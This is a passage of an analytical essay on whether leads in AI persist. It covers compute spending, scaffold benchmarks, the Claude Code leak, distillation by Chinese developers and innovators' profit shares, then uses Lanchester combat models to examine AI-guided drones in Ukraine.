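The measure that matters depends on the customer. Fogelson and colleagues compare a programmer who checks an agent's code every few hours with one who wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible. The first will eventually find cheap and expensive models almost equally good, while the second will keep paying for the best one. Organisations that allow more autonomy are therefore the most likely to keep funding the leader's compute. A small advantage also remains valuable in contests. Any cheap phone can beat the world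 chess champion, but it would still lose to a stronger chess program.

Fogelson and colleagues also point out that the richer developer's budget can keep growing only if its revenue does. If most customers' needs are limited, spending will slow and the gap in compute may shrink.

### Whether compute decides the lead

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that got ahead without the most compute. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025, the year before it passed OpenAI in revenue. Anthropic has since been catching up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. These figures fit a loop in which good products bring in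 revenue that pays for more compute, but they don't show that compute produced the good products.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some ahead of every competitor's, with fewer than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour in training. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in that quarter.

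Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because developers need compute for much more than a final training run. They also use it to serve customers and test ideas. The previous section showed how a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back research. A rival that knew Anthropic's methods could easily afford to repeat one of its training runs, but the experiments that found those methods would be harder to fund.

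Comparing American and Chinese AI companies suggests that a large advantage in resources produces only a fairly short lead. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months. Horinger is only one site, so the 7% figure does not compare the two countries' total computing power, and copying by Chinese firms may explain part of why the lag is so short.

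Falling costs also limit the advantage of a larger budget. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10 today will cost $1 in about 11 months, so a user with a tenth of the leader's budget for running models is about that far behind. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had estimated a five- to tenfold annual fall, which would make the delay 12 to 17 months. The leader can use the same savings to run more agents or stronger ones, so the follower only matches what the leader could do earlier.

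### Chips, memory and electricity

A company can't immediately turn revenue into compute when suppliers have none to sell. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and in the third it spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on compute under short-term contracts. The company says this compute costs significantly more than compute reserved years ahead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) informally estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold.

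The size of the whole industry will also limit how fast the largest developers can grow. Anthropic now spends on compute at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $640 billion, close to the nearly $700 billion that Axios expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026. Epoch AI's chip data show total computing capacity growing only 2.6-fold in a year. A developer can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share, and Epoch AI finds that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Once a developer can no longer increase its share, its growth depends on how fast manufacturers can expand.

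Memory is one constraint on the production of AI chips. It makes up 63% of their component cost, up from 52% in early 2024, and only three companies make nearly all of the fast memory they need. Production can still rise quickly for some chips. The total computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom ships for Google doubled in one quarter, to the equivalent of two million H100s.

Data centres take longer, because connecting one to the electricity grid can take years, however much money the builder has. Some companies generate their own power in the meantime, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. A data centre that uses a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and equip, so Anthropic's share sales could pay for about three.

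Shortages of chips and power can help either a leader or a follower. A company that reserves them early gets them more cheaply, and a rival that raises the same amount of money a year later may have to wait for the next factory or power line to be built. But if the leader underestimates its own growth, it has to pay short-term prices or turn away customers, whom a follower with spare capacity can serve.

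## Copying agent software and models, and who keeps the profit

Even if a follower can't buy as many chips as the leader, it can copy some of what the leader built with them. Some parts of an AI agent are much easier to copy than others.

| Part of the agent | How a rival can get it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rent the same one, download an open-weight one, or train its own | Cost of compute, developers that refuse access |
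| Scaffold | Read published code, or rebuild it from how the product behaves | Very little |
| Tools, such as email and databases | Connect to the same ones through a shared protocol | Owners that refuse access |
| Private data | Collect similar data, buy it or generate it | Contracts, privacy rules and time |
| Operating know-how | Hire experienced people or learn by running agents | Much of it is unwritten |

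### What a better scaffold adds

Programmers also call the scaffold a harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured how much it matters by running seven models in three scaffolds on problems from real software projects. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, only lets the model type commands. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products that have their own tools for searching and editing files and automatically shorten long conversations. Liu and Han also reran the same combinations of model and scaffold unchanged, because an agent often fails a task it has solved before.

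On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning one scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the tasks in Anthropic's own Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Forty-five tasks are too few to detect a small difference, but a larger set of 445 gave similar results. In eight of 12 comparisons on the larger set, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than five percentage points. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode was eight to nine points behind with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

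*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 tasks with different scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) concluded that the developers' own scaffolds made no large difference to the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

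Some earlier studies found much larger effects. In one that Liu and Han cite, five scaffolds running the same model scored up to 27.4 points apart. But one of those scaffolds scored either 19.1% or 73.4%, depending on how well the researchers connected it to the test. Scaffolds matter when a model can take in only a little text at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens and had the scaffold shorten old results and respond when work stalled. The number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Models that can read more text need less of this help, so a better model can make a clever scaffold unnecessary.

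Model upgrades have brought larger gains than scaffold changes. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), one scaffold's score rose from 49.0% to 73.2% when its model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4. Three different scaffolds running Opus 4 or 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

The scaffold has a bigger effect on cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task. More elaborate software isn't necessarily better, since another study cited by Liu and Han found that token use nearly doubled over 35 successive releases of one scaffold without a significant gain in score.

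In these tests, the agent works on a task alone, so they don't measure how well a scaffold helps people set permissions, notice mistakes and step in. That help could matter more to a firm deciding how much autonomy to allow.

### The Claude Code leak

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). An intern at a blockchain startup found it and posted a link. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the code had more than 512,000 lines, and other programmers had copied it over 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it.

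VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". Anthropic's later sales suggest that the damage was limited. VentureBeat put Anthropic's revenue at a reported $19 billion a year in March, and its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, about 3.6 times as much. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the leak, but its customers clearly didn't stay because the scaffold was secret. Anyone who copied Claude Code still had to pay for a model to run in it.

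A scaffold could be harder to replace if the developer trained its model to work with that scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's records scored up to 29 points lower when moved to another. Opus 5.5 showed no such dependence on Claude Code.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Copying a model's abilities takes more work. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and a developer trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters or code. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, describes an example from 2024. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to improve one of Alibaba's models.

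The student is usually less capable than the teacher, especially if it is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results for students of DeepSeek's R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics test. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used networks of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

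One of the advisory's timelines can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on outputs from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the error is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's details.

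China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. It called distillation "a neutral technical means" and said American companies also use it, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July talks, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

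### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The amount of copying seems to have varied widely between companies. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, and describes DeepSeek's share as too small to have noticeably affected its next model.

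Beren's *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from trial and error on tasks a computer can check. Beren, whose company distils models, adds that Chinese developers could pay experts in China for similar data, though this would be slower and more expensive. Cutting off distillation would therefore make a follower's progress more expensive but wouldn't stop it.

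Epoch AI's estimate is between these positions. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation would then be a major reason the followers are so close behind, but other factors would explain much of their progress. MiniMax and Zhipu also still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would be unnecessary if copying gave them everything they needed.

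American companies copy too. China's leading developers have mostly published details of their models and charged much less than American developers, according to *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a report for a US congressional commission. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

### How far behind the followers are

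Estimates of the lag depend on the test. Those below come from Epoch AI, CAISI (the US government's testing centre), the study *How far behind are open models?*, and Britain's AI institute, whose result appears in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Comparison with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, combined benchmarks, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
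| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks (same study) | 8–10 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber capabilities, August 2026 (Britain's AI institute) | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |

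Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident, but can't easily tune it to questions they have never seen. The longer lag on private benchmarks is therefore probably a better guide to how far models trail on unfamiliar work. It is also close to Chinese models' average lag behind American ones since 2023, which is seven months.

A short lag in months can still mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a combined index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60. The lag also grows between releases. If a follower is four months behind when it releases a model and releases nothing for the next three months, it falls seven months behind.

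According to *How far behind are open models?*, open-weight models were closest to the leaders in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI measured a gap about one month wider in early 2026 than in October 2025, but that change is too small to show that the leaders are pulling away.

The gaps between the leading developers' public models did not clearly widen in 2026 either. In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2 on Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2. OpenAI's lead over second place grew by about two points and its lead over third place shrank by about one, but both changes are smaller than the uncertainty in a single score.

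On the 51 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, published in October, Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 98% and its Fable 5.1 solved 92%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 90% and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 solved 88%. Dan and colleagues say the test can't separate these four models. A test that the best models can almost completely solve would also fail to show a growing gap between them.

All these comparisons leave out most unreleased models, so they probably understate the leaders' advantage. Suppose a leader uses a new model for three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its own models immediately. A public lag of four months then means a real lag of seven. But withholding a model doesn't stop others from catching up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about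 as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

### What slows copying

Secrecy protects training methods better than it protects scaffolds, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show how highly it values its training methods. But rivals can learn what is possible from a successful product. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers made their own reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

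A developer can also sell its best model only to selected customers, or not sell it at all. This makes distillation difficult, but the developer gives up revenue that could pay for compute. The US agencies suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, which would harm honest customers if the developer identified the wrong accounts. Access limits can also hurt agent makers. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a coding company, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

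Trade-secret law is easier to use against people who take documents than against companies that hire a competitor's staff. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers. In February a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had obtained xAI's secrets by recruiting its staff, though xAI could amend the complaint. California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so companies there lack one of the barriers that protected trading firms.

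Tacit knowledge is what people know but haven't written down, such as which failed experiments are worth another try. A rival can hire one person who has some of it, but may need a whole team to use it. The same is true of a firm's knowledge of where its agents make expensive mistakes.

### Why inventors often lose the profit

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece explained why imitators often earn more from an invention than the inventor does. Who profits more depends on how easy the invention is to copy and on who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to sell it, such as factories, distribution or a service network. If copying is easy and these assets are scarce, their owners can take most of the profit.

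One of Teece's examples is EMI, a British music and electronics company that began selling CT scanners in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and repairs, which General Electric was much better able to provide. EMI lost its market leadership within six years and left the business within eight.

Companies that build agents on rented models are in a similar position to EMI. Their scaffolds are easy to copy, and their suppliers sell competing agents. In June 2025, Cursor changed its $20 monthly plan from a fixed number of fast requests to $20 of model use at the suppliers' list prices. If a customer used the whole allowance and Cursor paid list price, nothing would be left for Cursor's other costs. If Cursor's own model handled half of that work at a fifth of the price, the bill would fall to $12, leaving $8.

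This gives an agent maker a strong reason to train its own models, as Cursor does with Composer. It can start from another company's model. Cursor built Composer 2, released in 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The House Homeland Security Committee has investigated Cursor's maker, Anysphere, along with Airbnb and DoorDash, over American companies' use of Chinese models.

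Cheap open-weight models also limit what the developers of the best models can charge for ordinary work. When both models ran in OpenCode on Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 38 at a cost of about $0.46 per solved task, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 at about $0.10. A firm with reliable automatic tests could try DeepSeek first and send only the failures to Claude, which would cut its bill by up to 45%. Anthropic would then earn money only on the work that DeepSeek couldn't do.

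Open-weight models may not stay this cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

### Model developers and chip suppliers

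Model developers' models are hard to copy for several months, but the developers spend most of what they earn from them on staying ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, even though their revenue grew by nearly half in three months. Selling their own agents gives them a complementary asset and a direct relationship with customers, which could let them keep more of the profit if models become interchangeable.

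So far the clearest profits have gone to chip suppliers. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia made a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 73.4%. Nearly every AI developer needs advanced chips and few companies can make them, so Nvidia earns money whichever developer is most successful.

Cloud companies are in a weaker position because they compete with one another and many of them buy Nvidia's chips. Google is an exception, since it designs its own chips and rents them to Anthropic. If more developers switch to such chips, Nvidia's margin will probably fall.

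### The small share that innovators keep

Over longer periods, customers have received most of the value of new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in US business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that they kept about 7% at first and that competition reduced their profits by about 20% a year.

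Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society from now on. The innovator gets $7 of that in the first year and 20% less each year after that. If people value money a year from now about 8% less than money today, the innovator's total is worth roughly $26 today and society's about $1,200. The innovator's share is then about 2.2%, which matches Nordhaus's figure.

The 20% annual rate of erosion is an average inferred from economy-wide data, and it covers only profit above the normal return on investment. Google has kept large profits from search for far longer than that rate implies. But if competitors match an AI model within a year, its developer's profit could erode much faster, unless the developer keeps releasing better models.

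### When the premium becomes a cost everyone pays

In the example at the start, the permissive software firm finished a project in 92.5 hours and the cautious firm needed 100. If an hour costs $100, the permissive firm saves $750. Suppose it spends $150 per project on the tests and monitoring that make unattended work safe. While the cautious firm still requires approvals, the permissive firm can charge just under the cautious firm's cost of $10,000, win the contract and keep almost $600 as extra profit.

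Once the cautious firm learns to work the same way, the two firms can undercut each other until the price is about $9,400 and the customer gets the $600. Both firms still pay for tests and monitoring, but neither earns anything extra from autonomy. Unlike the race between trading firms, this competition leaves customers with cheaper software.

The permissive firm can keep part of the saving if customers find it hard to switch, or if it owns something scarce that makes its agents more useful, such as years of private records. If one company controls the only model good enough for the work, it can raise its price and take much of the $600 from both firms.

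Competition also makes the looser rule hard to reverse. At a price of $9,400, a firm that went back to approving every step would lose $600 on each project, even if it had good reason to think unattended agents were becoming dangerous.

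## Lanchester's equations and autonomous weapons: speed, numbers and attrition

A small military advantage could compound much faster than a commercial one. A firm that falls behind can keep its staff and copy the leader later, but an army that falls behind in a battle loses the soldiers and weapons it would need to catch up. The usual mathematics for this comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published equations for battle losses in 1916.

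### Why numbers count twice

Suppose a red force of R units fights a green force of G units. Each red unit destroys r green units a day, and each green unit destroys g red ones:

red losses per day = g × G

green losses per day = r × R

These equations describe aimed fire, in which every unit can find a target and shoot at it. MacKay (2006), in *Lanchester combat models*, solves them by dividing one by the other, which removes time from the problem. The result is Lanchester's square law:

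r × R² − g × G² = constant

In a fight to the finish, the side with more fighting strength wins. Fighting strength is each unit's effectiveness times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because each extra unit both shoots at the enemy and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 1,000 red units fight 800 equally effective green ones, red destroys all 800 and loses only 400, leaving √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors.

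When fire is unaimed and shells fall at random on an area, a force with more units there suffers more hits, so each side's losses depend on both sides' numbers. This gives the linear law, in which r × R − g × G stays constant. Lanchester also applied it to ancient battles, which he saw as a series of duels.

| Start of the fight | Winner's survivors, square law | Winner's survivors, linear law |
|---|---|---|
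| 1,000 against 800, equally effective | 600 | 200 |
| 1,000 each, one side 10% more effective | About 300 | About 90 |
| 1,100 against 1,000, equally effective | About 460 | 100 |

Under the square law, even a 1% edge in effectiveness leaves about 100 survivors out of 1,000.

For small leads, the square law has the same form as the earlier equation for the lead, with a premium of r − g and a feedback rate of r + g. If each unit destroys a hundredth of an enemy unit a day, a small percentage lead doubles about every 35 days. Under the linear law, the log lead rises by the same amount every day, so it grows but doesn't compound.

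### Survivors and replacements

Survivors can carry an advantage into the next fight. If the side that is 10% more effective keeps its 300 survivors and both sides then bring in 1,000 fresh units, it starts the second fight with 1,300 units and ends with about 890. If both sides add another 1,000 units, it ends the third fight with about 1,630.

The loser can stop this by replacing its losses faster. In the first fight, 49 extra units would have cancelled the 10% edge in effectiveness. In the second, the loser would need about 365 more fresh units than the winner, because it also has to match the winner's survivors from the first. Replacement works best early. A country with more recruits and factories can keep fighting after several defeats that would force a smaller one to stop.

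### Missile salvos and the value of firing first

Lanchester's equations assume a steady stream of losses. In a missile battle, a fleet's missiles can arrive all at once, and the defenders can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model of such exchanges in 1995:

ships lost per salvo = (accurate missiles − missiles shot down) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

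Suppose two fleets have ten ships each. Every ship fires four accurate missiles and can shoot down three incoming ones, and two hits disable a ship. If both fleets fire together, ten of the 40 missiles fired at each fleet get through and disable five ships.

If red instead has 10% more missiles, fourteen get through and green loses seven ships, while red still loses five. In the second salvo, red's five ships fire 22 missiles at three green ships that can stop only nine, which is more than enough to disable all three. Red stops all 12 of green's missiles, so the 10% advantage decides the battle in two salvos.

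Firing first gives an even larger advantage. If equal fleets meet and red fires before green can respond, green loses five of its ten ships, and red can shoot down all 20 missiles fired by the rest. Red's first salvo halves green's ability to fight back, whereas winning a race in high-frequency trading only earned a firm money.

These results depend on the defence being almost overwhelmed. If each ship could shoot down five missiles, neither the extra missiles nor the first shot would do any damage.

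### How well the equations fit real battles

*A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) tested the square law on the 1945 battle in which US forces captured the island of Iwo Jima from Japan. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the test with modern methods. The Americans landed 54,000 troops and added 19,000 within six days, against 21,500 Japanese troops. On Engel's estimates, each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker. But the Americans had 3.4 times as many troops, which the square law counts as an advantage of about 11.5 (3.4 squared), so they still had the greater fighting strength.

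The model's excellent fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Engel had daily figures only for the American side, so the Japanese numbers come from the model itself. Stymfal found that many other equations fit almost as well, and that the defenders' effectiveness varied widely from day to day, although the model treats it as constant.

Later researchers had daily records for both sides in two larger battles, one of which was the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, Germany's last major offensive in the west. Bracken's *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995) used ten days of it and favoured the linear law. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) covered the whole campaign, added air sorties and concluded that neither law fits. He preferred a "log law", in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, not the enemy's.

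The other battle was Kursk, where huge German and Soviet forces fought in 1943. Lucas and Turkes tested all three laws on both battles in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004). In *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), Lucas and Dinges then counted only the troops who fought each day at Kursk. The table gives the share of variation that each law explains (R²), where 1 is a perfect fit. The figures for the two larger battles come from *Putting the art before the force*, a 2010 review by Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce.

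| Battle and study | Square law | Linear law | Log law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima (Stymfal) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Ardennes (Lucas and Turkes) | About 0.3 | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |
| Kursk (Lucas and Turkes) | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| Kursk, troops in combat (Lucas and Dinges) | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The Iwo Jima figures are not strictly comparable with the others because they measure how well a law matches total troop strength, which changes smoothly and is much easier to match than fluctuating daily losses.

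Lucas and Dinges also split Kursk into four phases, such as attacking prepared defences and withdrawing. All three laws then explained about 80% of the variation, but so did assuming the average loss for each phase. Once they accounted for what an army was doing, the balance of numbers explained almost nothing more.

Pincombe and colleagues found that Soviet losses at Kursk, relative to German ones, tended to be higher on days when the Soviets had relatively more troops, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law implies the opposite. One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. They also found that for most of the battle the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers there, whereas Lanchester's equations assume that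 twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots.

The Battle of Britain only partly fits Lanchester's square law. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, found that British losses rose with the number of German sorties to the power of 1.2, and German losses with the same number to the power of 0.9. If the Germans flew twice as many sorties, British losses rose about 2.3-fold and German losses about 1.9-fold. The British result is close to the square law, but the German result isn't, because under that law German losses should depend on how many sorties the British flew.

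The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) says of the tests of Lanchester's equations on the Ardennes and Kursk campaigns, "They failed." MacKay is more forgiving in *Lanchester combat models*, because good records usually describe a series of different small engagements, whereas the model assumes one continuous slaughter without tactics. This is a fair defence, but it also means that few real battles meet the model's conditions. The square law explains why concentrated numbers can matter so much, but it can't support a forecast that a 10% edge in autonomous weapons would win a war.

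### What autonomy could add

Most small attack drones need one pilot each. If software let one operator direct four at once, an army could put four times as many drones into a fight, which under the square law is worth as much as making each drone 16 times as effective. The army would also use up its drones four times as fast, so production would soon limit how many it could field.

Price matters for the same reason. Suppose autonomy doubles a drone's effectiveness but also doubles its price, so a fixed budget buys half as many. The army's fighting strength stays the same under the linear law but halves under the square law. Cheap autonomy avoids this problem. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from an American think tank, describes a guidance unit that costs $50 to $100.

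Autonomy also makes a drone harder to stop by jamming the radio link to its pilot. In the systems CSIS describes, the pilot chooses a target and software flies the final approach, so losing the link at that point no longer matters. Autonomy also removes the signal delay of two to three seconds that makes moving targets hard to hit. In the salvo model, a faster response is valuable mainly when it lets one side fire before the other can.

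### Hit rates in Ukraine

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80% and cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The two claims are consistent. If each attempt is independent, nine drones with a 15% chance each have a 77% chance of at least one hit, about the same as one drone with a 75% chance.

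These figures are estimates from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment. CSIS did not compare matched groups of drones, and units may use the guided ones on easier targets. A hit may also damage a tank without destroying it, because the software can't reliably strike a chosen part of a vehicle.

Autonomous guidance helps the best pilots less. CSIS was told that highly skilled operators succeed 30–50% of the time without it, so it roughly doubles their hit rate, compared with a fivefold rise for an average pilot. Operators can also learn the autonomous functions in a day or less. Like the AI assistant for customer support, the technology helps novices most, so an army short of experienced pilots gains more from it.

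Few drones had such guidance at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Even if each had made five times as many hits as an ordinary drone, they would have raised total hits by only about 2%.

The scale of drone use has since grown, but the figures rarely separate autonomous drones from piloted ones. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a 2026 Hudson Institute report, Kasapoğlu says Ukraine deploys hundreds of thousands of drones a month and cites estimates that drones caused 70–80% of both sides' casualties in 2025. People still fly or supervise most of these drones. According to the Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's defence minister claimed that 35,203 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in April 2026, while Russia gained 141 square kilometres. That would be about 250 casualties per square kilometre, but the casualty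 count comes from one side and includes losses from every kind of weapon.

The strongest recent claim for autonomy concerns attacks on supply lines. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute, describes semi-autonomous drones that fly 30 to 200 kilometres and keep working when the Russians jam them. Analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, when Russia suffered its first net loss of territory in years. The strikes may have contributed to that loss, but they averaged only about four a day along a very long front, and Rob Lee, an American expert on the Russian military, also credits better Ukrainian tactics against small groups of infiltrating soldiers.

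All these figures come from a war in which people still make most decisions to attack. They give some idea of what an army gains when software flies the last part of a mission, but little evidence about the effects of letting software choose the targets.

### Whether drone losses feed on themselves

Under Lanchester's square law, an advantage compounds because every casualty leaves the enemy with one fewer shooter to fire back. In Ukraine, drones mostly hit infantry and vehicles, while the pilots sit some distance behind the front. Killing enemy infantry doesn't directly reduce the number of enemy drones in the air, so an advantage in drones doesn't automatically compound.

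An advantage can compound if one side targets the other's drone pilots. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, describes how Russia attacks drone operators, jammers and radars to push Ukraine's pilots further from the front. The pilots then can't reach as far into Russian-held territory or watch as much of the battlefield, which makes the next Russian attack easier. Russia created a special organisation, Rubicon, partly to do this. Kasapoğlu puts its size at about 1,450 people in 2025 and 5,000 by spring 2026.

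Autonomy could weaken this loop, because drones that need less piloting leave the enemy fewer pilots to hunt. It could also speed the loop up if software finds hidden pilots faster than people do.

The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, and drones come closer to this than rifles do. Ukrainian positions often hold two or three soldiers and lie 50 metres apart, so most soldiers can't shoot at the same enemy, but drones from neighbouring sectors can converge on it. Watling notes that an attacker who masses troops therefore faces an equally concentrated response, which mostly helps the defender.

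### Countermeasures, supply and mistaken targets

A defender who can't jam a drone can still shoot it down, hide from it or put a net in its way. Around 10% of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets, according to a RUSI study reported by Militarnyi (*Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*). Russia can't protect everything, but it shoots down the vast majority of drones around the sites it chooses to defend, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Ukraine responds by attacking undefended sites, especially those where a few hits can start a large fire.

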